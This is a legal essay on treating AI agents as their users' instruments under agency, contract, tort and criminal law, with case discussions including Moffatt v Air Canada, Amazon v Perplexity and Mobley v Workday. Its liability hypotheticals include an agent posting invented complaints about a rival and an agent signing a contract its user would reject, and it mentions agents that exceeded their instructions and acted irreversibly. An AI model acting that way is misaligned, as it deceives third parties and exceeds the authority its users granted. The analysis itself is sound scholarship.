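# Treating AI agents as legal instruments: where the rule stops tracking intent and causation

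## What it means to call something a person's instrument

An instrument is a thing, an animal or sometimes a human being whose actions the law attributes to whoever uses it. For example, a burglar who forces a window with a crowbar has forced the window. Judges developed this rule for simple tools, then applied it to trained animals, vehicles and computer programs. Many lawyers now apply it to AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on other systems.

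The standard American statement of the rule is in the Restatement (Third) of Agency of 2006, a summary of judge-made law that courts often cite, though no legislature enacted it. Section 1.04(5) defines a "person", and only a person can be a principal (someone for whom another acts) or an agent (the one who acts). Comment e of the official commentary on that section ties personhood to the capacity to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Neither an object nor an animal can therefore fill either role, as Seng and Tan (2021) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*. The comment also addresses software explicitly, in a sentence quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026): "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

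In one of the comment's illustrations, an owner has trained a dog to fetch beer from a neighbourhood store, which the owner pays afterwards. When the dog makes the trip without being told to, the owner must still pay. Seng and Tan read this as the owner buying the beer through the dog, rather than the dog buying it on the owner's behalf.

The Restatement's notes weigh against the idea that a dog is an instrument because it has no real purposes of its own. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, cites a passage there from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that animals have desires and aversions in a full sense, so a cat stalking a bird really is stalking it. The cat still holds no rights and owes no duties. If legal capacity is the whole reason for the rule, software could remain an instrument however purposeful it became. Yet the same notes also describe electronic agents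 as tools without independent volition, a different reason that better technology could undermine. The words "at present" fit the point about volition better than the point about capacity. Kolt takes them to leave room for another rule as technology advances, though he reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not legal agents today. Powell argues that autonomous systems should count as persons for the purposes of agency law.

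### Three attributions in one

To call something a person's instrument is to say that the person did the act, had whatever state of mind went with it, and caused the resulting harm.

When a man smashes a shop window with a hammer, the hammer moves because his arm moves, so the blow is clearly his. He chose the target, the hammer has no aim of its own, and nobody makes a further choice between the swing and the breakage. The movement, purpose and force all come from him at almost the same moment, so once a court finds that he broke the window, it doesn't need to examine each one separately.

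The dog fits the idea of an instrument less well. The owner did nothing on the day of the unordered trip and may have been asleep. The purchase is still easy to attribute to him, because he set up the arrangement with the store and wanted beer fetched in general, so an intention he formed weeks earlier covers this trip too. But suppose the dog knocks over a cyclist on the way home. The owner still has to pay for the beer, but he plainly did not intend the collision, and whether he legally caused it depends on what he could have expected of the dog.

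In a task that Kolt borrows from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Suppose the agent posts invented complaints about a rival's product and the rival loses sales. The posts went out from the user's account, so there is a fair case that posting them was her act. It is much less clear that she meant to deceive anyone, since she asked for profit and may never have seen the posts. Whether she caused the lost sales depends on how the law treats the point at which the agent's output became a false complaint rather than, say, a price cut.

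### Mental states, causes and kinds of liability

Legal systems draw the lines between mental states in slightly different places, but a burnt fence can illustrate the main ones. A woman who sets fire to her neighbour's fence to get rid of it acts with intent, because destroying it is her purpose. If she burns down her own shed for the insurance money, certain that the fence beside it will burn too, she acts with knowledge. If she lights a bonfire in a high wind, sees that sparks may reach the fence and carries on, she is reckless, because she consciously runs a serious and unjustified risk. If she never thinks about the wind, though any careful person would have, she is negligent. Negligence is more a failure to take reasonable care than a state of mind.

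These differences decide cases. Where a rule requires intent, proof of carelessness will not do, however bad the carelessness was.

The bonfire is a but-for cause of the damage if the fence would still be standing without it. This test is too broad on its own, because selling the woman matches would also count as a cause, so courts add limits. One limit is foreseeability. The woman is responsible for the burnt fence because a reasonable person would expect that a bonfire might spread, but probably not for the heart attack of a stranger who sees the smoke from a passing train. Another limit is the intervening act. If a passer-by pulls a burning branch from the bonfire and throws it into a barn, that deliberate choice will usually break the legal link between the woman and the damage to the barn, even though her bonfire is still a but-for cause of it.

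The kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but its exact route matters much less. If it was foreseeable that sparks would reach the fence, it matters little that they got there through a gutter full of dry leaves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) builds on this. It argues that because published incidents have already shown deployed agents exceeding their instructions and doing irreversible things, a given agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and doesn't excuse its deployer (whoever puts it into service). This argument is strong for negligence but much weaker for intent, because a deployer can expect a system to do something harmful sooner or later without wanting, or knowing of, a particular wrong.

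Liability can also arise without any fault on the defendant's part. Under vicarious liability, one person pays for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, as when a bakery compensates a cyclist whom its driver hits while making deliveries. Strict liability requires no proof of fault. In many places, a firm that blasts rock must pay for its neighbours' cracked walls however carefully it laid the charges. Product liability falls on those who make and sell defective goods, such as the manufacturer of a toaster that catches fire. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that, in the United States, the defect may lie in the design, manufacture or warnings, and the injured person can sue anyone in the supply chain. Courts usually apply strict liability in these cases, but for design defects they often compare the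 product with alternative designs, which comes close to a negligence test.

Gabison and Xian think that AI agents become less like products and more like services as they gain autonomy, and that negligence backed by vicarious liability may then suit them better. They would also apply two forms of direct fault from employment law. Negligent selection means giving an agent a job without checking that the agent is fit for it, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor the agent reasonably afterwards.

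Vicarious liability is difficult to borrow, however, because it makes one party liable for another's wrong, and an instrument owes no duties and so cannot commit a wrong. Under the instrument rule, the user is liable for her own wrong. Where the law requires intent or knowledge, a claimant or prosecutor must therefore prove that she or another human had it, because there is no guilty employee. Under strict liability, they need not prove intent or knowledge, but they must still prove causation.

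### Instruments and legal agents

People most often confuse an instrument with a legal agent, and using the word "agent" for both adds to the confusion. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) distinguish an agent in computer science, which is a tool that adds to a person's capacity, from a legal agent, which extends the principal's legal personality.

A legal agent must be a person who has agreed to the role. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when the principal assents to the agent acting on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents to do so. Seng and Tan observe that even a child who understands enough to consent and to do the act can be an agent, and can bind a parent to a purchase that would not bind the child. The computer on which the child places the order cannot be an agent, because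 it is not a person.

A principal's consent gives an agent authority, within limits. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for no more than $100. The postal service costs $75 and a private courier $95. An agent who picks the courier because it is more dependable has used discretion within her authority. If she spends $150, she has probably gone beyond it and owes the principal the extra $50.

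If software takes the human agent's place, the user bears the $50 loss unless she can recover it from the developer or the deployer, because a program has no money and made no promise. Seng and Tan find the same gap for the third party. A human agent who exceeds her authority breaks an implied promise to the third party that she had it, but software can make no such promise. If the third party's claim went against the software's owner instead, the owner would be both principal and agent.

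The principal of a human agent can sometimes refuse to be bound by a contract because the agent had no authority to make it, unless the principal led the other side to reasonably believe otherwise. A person who acts through an instrument cannot use this defence, since nobody exceeds her own authority. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, sees the defence as a reason not to use agency law for AI, because it would release the principal exactly when the system has gone furthest beyond her control. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt also quotes, stresses that agency law was built for intelligent helpers who have varying amounts of discretion and sometimes act directly against their instructions.

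Chesterman's point is sound for contracts but weaker for accidents and other civil wrongs. An employer's liability for those wrongs depends on whether the employee acted within the scope of employment. Under the American Law Institute's text, an employee leaves that scope only when she pursues an independent course of conduct that she does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The test therefore depends on the employee's intent. Applying it to software would require explaining what it means for software to intend something, and the instrument rule exists partly so that courts don't have to answer that question.

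### AI agents at the end of 2026

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues defined an AI agent as any system in which artificial intelligence chooses and carries out steps toward a goal without a person approving every step. The definition covers software, drones and vehicles, including agents that other agents have created.

Most software agents run on a language model, which by itself only turns text into text. If a user asks for an itinerary, the model writes one, but a person has to make the bookings. An agent can make the bookings itself because it runs the model in a loop. The user writes a task, and the model receives it with a description of the available tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. The model outputs a next step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. This repeats until the output marks the task as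 finished or some limit stops the run. A common standard, the Model Context Protocol, now governs how agents connect to tools, and another, Agent2Agent, governs how they exchange messages.

AI agents now take on larger tasks. Desai and Riedl describe agents planning, booking and paying for a two-week trip to Bora Bora, and writing, testing and deploying code. They also cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code going into the company's own codebase as of May 2026. Older software agents, such as web crawlers and automated stock traders, had a finite set of possible responses that an engineer could in principle list. Nobody could list every possible response of a system that can take any step its model can put into words as a command and a tool can execute.

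Such a system has discretion over means, since someone else sets the task and the system's own processing determines how to carry it out. Every user has to grant some discretion because, as Gabison and Xian note, writing down every contingency in advance would cost far too much. A shopping agent used this discretion when it spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, a real case that Riedl and Desai mention. An agent with discretion over ends could instead abandon the purchase and pursue a project of its own.

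Where the line falls depends on how the task is worded. "Buy a dozen eggs from this shop for under $6" leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. "Make $1 million" leaves it to decide what to sell, to whom and by what methods. Each of those choices is a means to the user's goal, but it also becomes a goal that dozens of later steps serve. A user who states a broad enough goal therefore also leaves the agent to choose many smaller ones.

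Seng and Tan would dispute that this changes the law. They argue that humans set the measure of performance, so even startling behaviour stays within parameters that humans defined. Their example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which astonished expert commentators in 2016 with a move that looked like a mistake but turned the game. In 2021 they described such systems as unable to handle an arbitrarily wide range of tasks. That description no longer fits well, but their legal argument does not depend on it, because a human still sets the goal. However, AlphaGo can make only the moves that the rules of Go allow, and none of those can defraud a customer or break into a server. An agent with a browser and a credit card works under no such rules unless somebody has written and enforced them, and the person who chose its goal may not have thought about the methods available to it.

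The beer-fetching dog had one errand and perhaps two routes to the store. As an instrument gains more discretion, the user's link to what it does may weaken at different rates for the act, the mental state and the causing of harm. Which of these three attributions fails first?

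## Whose act it is when a machine contracts, speaks or logs in

Courts had been attributing machines' acts to their owners for decades before anyone wrote a trading program. In *McCaughn v American Meter Co.* (1933), a US federal appeals court considered a meter that released gas when a customer put in a coin. The court regarded this as a sale to the customer, even though it happened "without any working human agency" (quoted in Seng and Tan).

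*Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971) shows more clearly where the human act lies. A driver took a ticket from a machine at the entrance to an English car park and was later injured inside. The ticket referred to conditions that excluded the owner's liability. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready for use, and the customer accepts by using it. The contract was complete by the time the ticket came out, so the conditions came too late to bind the driver. The owner's part in the contract was to install the machine and leave it running, much as the dog's owner in the Restatement's illustration set up his arrangement with the store.

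Software changed little at first. In *Software Solutions Partners v HMRC* (2007), an English tax case about a system brokers used to arrange insurance, the High Court accepted that an insurer could contract through the system even though nobody at the insurer looked at the individual policy. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall* (2004), a Singapore retailer's website had confirmed orders for laser printers at a mistakenly low price. Seng and Tan report that the automatic emails created contracts within minutes, but that the court undid them because of the mistake. The seller had acted through its website, but what it had meant was a separate question, which came up again in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over trading programs.

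Drafters then put the result into statutes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that almost every US state has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without an individual reviewing each step. In the official comments, the drafters called such a program a tool and wrote that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results because "the tool has no independent volition of its own". They also wrote that the intention to make a contract "flows from the programming and use of the machine".

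These are different explanations. Better technology could undermine the first, along with the similar remark in the Restatement's notes. If the intention comes from programming and use, what happens inside the machine hardly matters. But one person may program the machine and another may use it.

The drafters also considered programs that might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", learning from experience and devising new instructions for themselves. They said courts could then interpret the definition to recognise the new capabilities. Seng and Tan wrote in 2021 that the technology had not reached that point. An agent that writes a script, runs it and rewrites it after an error now comes close to the drafters' description, though it usually leaves the underlying model unchanged. It is less clear what should follow, because recognising new capabilities could mean either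 releasing a user from a surprising bargain or confirming that the definition covers more capable programs.

The 2005 UN convention on electronic communications in international contracts reaches the same result without a theory of volition. Under Article 12, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. The secretariat of UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, explained that an automatic message originates from the legal entity on whose behalf the system runs, and that the computer acquires no rights or duties.

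UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which states may choose to enact, adds an explicit rule of attribution. The parties can agree on how to decide whose action it is when an automated system acts. If they have not, the action belongs to the person who used the system to carry it out, and she cannot disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected. However, the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she did not. This is a sensible way to treat AI agents, because surprise no longer affects whose action it was, only whether the other party may rely on it. The rule assumes that one can tell who "used" the system.

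### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. But the answer linked to a page that allowed no claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

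Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. In February 2024 he awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

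*Moffatt v Air Canada* is a small-claims decision that binds no court, and the airline gave the tribunal almost no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal found that the chatbot's false statement was Air Canada's and that the airline had been careless in making it. Commentators often treat these two findings as one. If Moffatt had sued for fraud, the first finding would have stood, but he would also have had to show that a person at the airline knew the answer was false or did not care whether it was true. No one disputed that the chatbot was Air Canada's. It was on the airline's own site and answered questions about its fares.

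### Amazon v Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the customer's computer and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a customer tells the Assistant to find an item on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on how to move through the site. The browser then requests the pages from Amazon, as it would if the customer had clicked the links herself.

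Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts, Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. Under the federal statute, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000.

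On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. It barred Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of Amazon's store, according to Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026). In her view, customers had let Perplexity into their accounts, but Perplexity still needed Amazon's permission. The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

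At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the customer as giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He said much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. Both judges' remarks appear in a report on Stockopedia, a website for investors.

On 4 August the panel threw out the injunction. According to the law firm WSGR, the panel found that only the customer's browser communicated directly with Amazon's computers, and Perplexity's computers did not. It also held that the customer gained access with the Assistant's help, rather than Perplexity gaining access by using the Assistant as its own tool. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for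 statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes this passage at length. The panel was describing the Assistant as it "currently" is, much as the Restatement hedges with "at present". EFF, the digital-rights group whose brief the panel followed on the technical facts, pointed out afterwards that the panel did not need to answer Judge Hinderaker's question about intent.

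The line calling the Assistant a tool has drawn the most attention, but it rules out only the Assistant as a possible intruder. The customer and Perplexity both remain possible intruders, since "whoever" in the definition the panel cited includes companies. Calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle which of them controls it.

The panel needed further reasons to conclude that the tool was the customer's, and these are open to argument. The customer chose the task and her computer made the connection, but Perplexity's servers determined the steps. The panel observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs direction from the customer and instructions from Perplexity (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). That is a good reason to deny that the Assistant acts alone, but not to conclude that the customer, rather than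 Perplexity, acts through it.

Perplexity likened the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The comparisons differ in how much they imply the Assistant decides, since filling in an address involves no decisions and shopping involves many. The panel did not choose between them (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not, by itself, entry into Amazon's servers.

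Earlier cases were of limited help. In *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit had held a social media aggregator liable under the same statute, but it focused on authorization and largely assumed that the aggregator had gained access. In *Meta v BrandTotal* (2022), a lower court had found that a browser extension did not gain access by passively collecting data already on the user's computer. The Assistant did more than that extension, but here too the company's servers did not contact the website directly.

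The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity against liability, because the hacking statute carries criminal penalties. It worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) adds that the panel found little evidence of lasting harm to Amazon, partly because customers who chose the Assistant would blame it for any worse shopping experience. None of this would apply to a dispute about a contract or a careless mistake, where no one risks prison.

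The panel said it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The ruling covers only "access" under the hacking statutes, on the facts before the court. In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. Ropes & Gray stress that a different architecture might lead to a different result. If the browser ran in Perplexity's data centre rather than on the customer's laptop, Perplexity's machines would be the ones contacting Amazon. A court might then find that Perplexity had gained access, even if the customer typed the same request and received the same parcel. That distinction is defensible in a statute about breaking into computers, where the point of entry matters, but it would be a strange way to decide who bought the parcel.

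The law professor Eric Goldman, whose comments accompany McCarthy's post, expects courts to look more closely at what the suppliers of such software do for their users. At some point, which nobody has yet defined, the supplier does enough to become the one who legally acts. He also asks where the ruling leaves the customers, because if the access is theirs, any breach of Amazon's terms is theirs too.

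On 18 August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the decision had weakened website owners' power to set terms for AI agents entering secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the dispute returned to the lower court.

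Amazon changed its approach there. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit about its servers. If Amazon proves that Perplexity's servers did contact its own, the panel's answer to its first question loses its factual basis. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon was now treating the agent's visit as the customer's act, as the Ninth Circuit had, and holding the customer to her contract.

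### The software supplier as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v Workday*, the claimant is trying to hold a program's supplier liable, rather than its users. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says that it shut him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday would not have been his employer in any of those jobs, but US discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, and Mobley argues that Workday was one. He means an agent in the legal sense, a category that includes companies but not programs.

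In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to go forward. Mobley alleged that the software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than simply applying the employers' criteria by rote. It therefore performed, he argued, a task employers traditionally did themselves.

Under the instrument rule, the screening is Workday's act because the software is Workday's instrument, and under agency law, Workday performs that act as the employers' agent. The software's discretion counts against Workday, because the more the program decides, the less plausible it is that Workday merely supplied a tool. The Ninth Circuit gave no such weight to the fact that Perplexity's servers chose the Assistant's steps. The difference is partly due to the statutes, since the one in Perplexity's case concerns entry into a computer and the one in Workday's concerns decisions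 about applicants. Judge Lin was also deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim.

In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants. At a hearing in June 2026, Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, a position the judge found "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the court refused that month to dismiss the claims before it. The case was still open in late June 2026, and the court had not decided whether the software had discriminated.

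### Three kinds of error and three parties

Samir Chopra, a philosopher, and Laurence White, a lawyer, would treat the software as a legal agent. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), they argue that the instrument rule has produced inconsistent results in American courts and puts too much risk on users.

Seng and Tan re-examined the cases behind the charge of inconsistency. In *Marsh v American Locker*, a customer lost a parcel from a coin-operated locker, and the locker company was not held liable. Seng and Tan say this was because the company never had exclusive control of the contents, whereas an earlier commentator had concluded that a locker cannot consent to look after anything. In *Bernstein v Northwestern National Bank* (1945), a customer put a bag into a bank's night depository. The court held that the bank had custody of the bag but did not yet owe the customer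 the money, because the deposit was an offer that the bank still had to accept. Seng and Tan's argument is more convincing, because a human night porter authorised only to take in bags would have left the customer in the same position.

The dispute over risk is harder to settle. Chopra and White distinguish three ways a program can make a bad contract. In a specification error, the program correctly applies a rule that its user got wrong. In an induction error, a program with discretion generalizes from contracts its user would accept and makes one she would reject. In a malfunction error, faulty hardware or software keeps the user's rules from producing the intended result.

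Chopra and White apply these categories to eBay, where a user tells a bidding program run by the site to bid up to a maximum in someone else's auction. If the program were the user's legal agent, she would bear the losses from her own specification errors. Losses from induction and malfunction errors would fall at first on her or the seller, and whoever bore them could then recover from eBay, the operator with the most control. They argue that under the instrument rule, the user would be primarily liable for all three kinds of error.

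Seng and Tan reply that this assumes a single program. They count three, one each for the seller, the bidder and eBay, and treat each as the instrument of the party it serves. A bidder who enters the wrong maximum bears the resulting loss, as does a seller who misdescribes the goods. eBay, which developed and operates all three programs, bears the loss from malfunctions. This result is fair, but it does not follow from the instrument rule, because a program that is the bidder's instrument when she types the wrong number is still her instrument when it has a bug. eBay bears the loss because it controls the system and could have prevented the fault, which is a negligence argument.

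Suppose one firm develops a purchasing agent. A second firm, which runs a buying service for hotels, connects the agent to suppliers and sets its spending limits. A hotel manager then tells the agent to keep the hotel stocked with towels as cheaply as possible.

If the manager types 5,000 towels instead of 500, the hotel bears the loss under either theory. If the buying service sets the spending limit at ten times the agreed figure, Seng and Tan's approach works better, because they look for whoever entered the wrong rule, while Chopra and White's category covers only the user. If a bug sends every order twice, both theories eventually lead to the developer.

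But suppose the agent signs an exclusive two-year supply contract because that makes each towel cheaper. Nobody typed a wrong number and no code failed, yet the manager would have refused the deal. Chopra and White would let the hotel recover from the operator with the most control, but control is now divided. The developer trained the model, the buying service gave it the power to sign, and the manager set a goal and left the rest open. Seng and Tan's examples of such errors are a seller who forgot to restrict where an item could be sold and a bidder who picked the wrong auctioneer. By analogy, the error in the towel contract is that somebody failed to write a restriction. This works for a bidding program, which has few options. But an agent that can sign anything a supplier puts in front of it could be missing any number of restrictions, and each of the three parties can say that another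 should have written the one that mattered. The contract is equally hard to call a malfunction, because a malfunction departs from a rule and the manager's instruction contained hardly any rules.

This matters little to the towel supplier, which has a contract with the hotel under the instrument rule unless it knew or should have known that the order was a mistake. If the software were a legal agent, the hotel could try arguing that the software had no authority to sign for two years. The instrument rule is less helpful to the hotel, which, to pass the loss on, would have to prove which firm should have prevented the choice. Seng and Tan accept that tracing an error through code, training data and safeguards may take costly expert evidence, but they add that a dispute about the software's authority would require much the same inquiry.

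## Animals and innocent people used as instruments

Courts have treated dogs, nurses and airline staff as instruments even though, unlike a coin-operated gas meter, they have wishes that could conflict with those of the person using them. In these cases, judges had to decide what that person must have intended.

### Dogs under command

One morning in November 1972, a man entered an apartment in Massachusetts with a kitchen knife and a medium-sized German shepherd. He ordered the victim, who had just woken up, not to move. While he collected money and belongings, the dog roamed the bedroom, came within a couple of feet of the bed at one point, and went to him when he called.

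In *Commonwealth v. Tarrant* (1975), a jury convicted Tarrant of armed robbery for a robbery in which he had a knife and a dog. On appeal he argued that a dog, unlike a gun, is not dangerous in itself, so the prosecution had to prove that the dog had threatened the victim or that he had threatened to make it attack. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts held instead that a dog counts as a dangerous weapon if it appears able to inflict harm, the victim reasonably sees it that way, and the robber uses it intending to cause fear to further the robbery. The court applied the same reasoning it had used to uphold an earlier armed robbery conviction involving an unloaded gun. The knife alone might have supported Tarrant's conviction, but the judges could not tell which weapon the jury had relied on.

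The robber therefore had to intend that the dog frighten the victim, but he did not have to intend that it bite anyone, and the dog did not have to be one that would. If he had brought the dog only because he couldn't leave it at home, it would not have been a weapon under this test, even if the victim had been just as frightened.

When a dog bites, the handler's state of mind must relate to the attack. In the Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Commonwealth vs. Christopher Fettes* (2005), a 66-year-old landlady accused a man of letting his dog foul her building. His eight-month-old pit bull terrier had been calm until then. As she walked away, she heard him say a short phrase to it in a stern voice and saw him let out some of the leash. The dog lunged and bit her hand, causing nerve damage.

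The defendant argued that the prosecution had not shown that the dog was trained to attack, what he had said, or that the dog had not acted "of its own volition". The court upheld his conviction for assault and battery with a dangerous weapon. It held that the jury could infer either that he deliberately provoked the attack or that he was reckless when he intentionally loosened his grip. The prosecution did not have to prove that he wanted the dog to bite.

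In both cases the handler himself had the mental state from the start, and neither court looked for one in the dog. The instrument rule attributed only the dog's conduct to him.

### Animals that nobody sent

Shortly after midnight in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from work in Devon when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. The horse was one of three that Andrew and Susan Henley kept in a field nearby. Something that was never identified had frightened the horses so badly that they pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one, then ran about a mile to a busy main road.

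The trial judge rejected Mirvahedy's claim that the Henleys had fenced the field carelessly. Mirvahedy also relied on the UK's Animals Act 1971, under which an animal's keeper can be liable without fault. In the House of Lords' decision in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), Lord Nicholls explained that the Act divides animals by species. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults either are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or are likely to cause severe damage if they cause any. A tiger's keeper must pay for the damage it does, even if he caged it carefully and did not realise it was dangerous.

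For other species, including horses, a claimant must prove three things:

- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
- That likelihood came from characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or normally have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew of those characteristics.

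The second condition caused the difficulty, because any horse may bolt if something frightens it enough. *Bodey v Hall*, a later case, describes two readings that courts had considered. On the narrower reading, the condition applies only when a normally docile animal behaves out of character. The wider reading also includes behaviour that is typical of the species in particular circumstances, such as panic. The Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reports that the House of Lords chose the wider reading by three to two, so the Henleys were liable even though they had fenced the field adequately. In 2009 the government consulted on changing the Act, but no new legislation followed, according to Mulheron's *Liability for Animals* (2016).

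American law draws similar lines, summarised in sections 21 to 23 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts. Owners are strictly liable when their livestock stray onto other people's land and when their wild animals cause physical harm. Owners of other animals are strictly liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that the animal has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its category, and the harm results from that tendency. Panic is not abnormal in a horse, so an American court following this rule would probably have left Mirvahedy with only his negligence claim.

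The keeper's intentions are irrelevant under all these rules. Liability depends on keeping the animal and, for domestic species, on knowing something about it. This knowledge is much less specific than what criminal law usually requires. Under the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a model statute that influenced the criminal codes of 34 states, a person knowingly causes a result only if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. The Henleys knew that frightened horses bolt, but had no idea that theirs would do so that night.

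*The House of Lords and the Animals Act* (2003), a Cambridge Law Journal note on the case, suggests that strict liability is fair where keepers can control a risk much better than potential victims can. Its example is exotic animals, about which the public knows little. This is a good reason to make a keeper pay compensation, but no basis for convicting her of an offence that requires intent.

### People who do not know what they are doing

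In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse did not, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The Australian Attorney-General's Department explains in *Innocent agency* that the law treats the boy's act as the mother's, and she is guilty of murder because she intended the death.

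Judges developed this doctrine because, at common law, a person who arranged for someone else to commit a crime was ordinarily liable only if that other person was guilty. Someone who used a small child could therefore escape liability. In *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), the High Court of Australia quoted a definition that the English Law Commission had written in 1972. Under that definition, the defendant must intentionally cause the external elements of the offence to be committed, at least partly, by someone who is innocent because he lacks either the required fault or legal capacity.

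Two of the judges in *Pinkstone* thought the word "agent" only caused confusion here, because the intermediary need not have any authority from the defendant. They preferred "innocent instrument", as Justice Stephen had in *White v Ridley* (1978), and traced "instrument" in this sense to an English treatise of 1803.

Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code has two elements, according to a textbook passage, *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*. The defendant must have the mental state sufficient for the offence, and he must cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in the conduct. Recklessness is therefore enough if the offence requires no more. The federal equivalent, section 2(b) of Title 18 of the US Code, applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if he or another person did it directly.

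The federal wording fits software better than the American Law Institute's code, which defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. An AI agent therefore cannot be the innocent person in section 2.06. A prosecutor can still treat the agent as a tool and charge a user who sets out to commit fraud with committing the offence herself. However, the code also defines an "act" as a bodily movement. On a literal reading, the user's act is typing the instruction, and the agent's conduct has to be treated as a consequence of it. The prosecution's case then depends much more on causation.

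### When the intermediary departs from the plan

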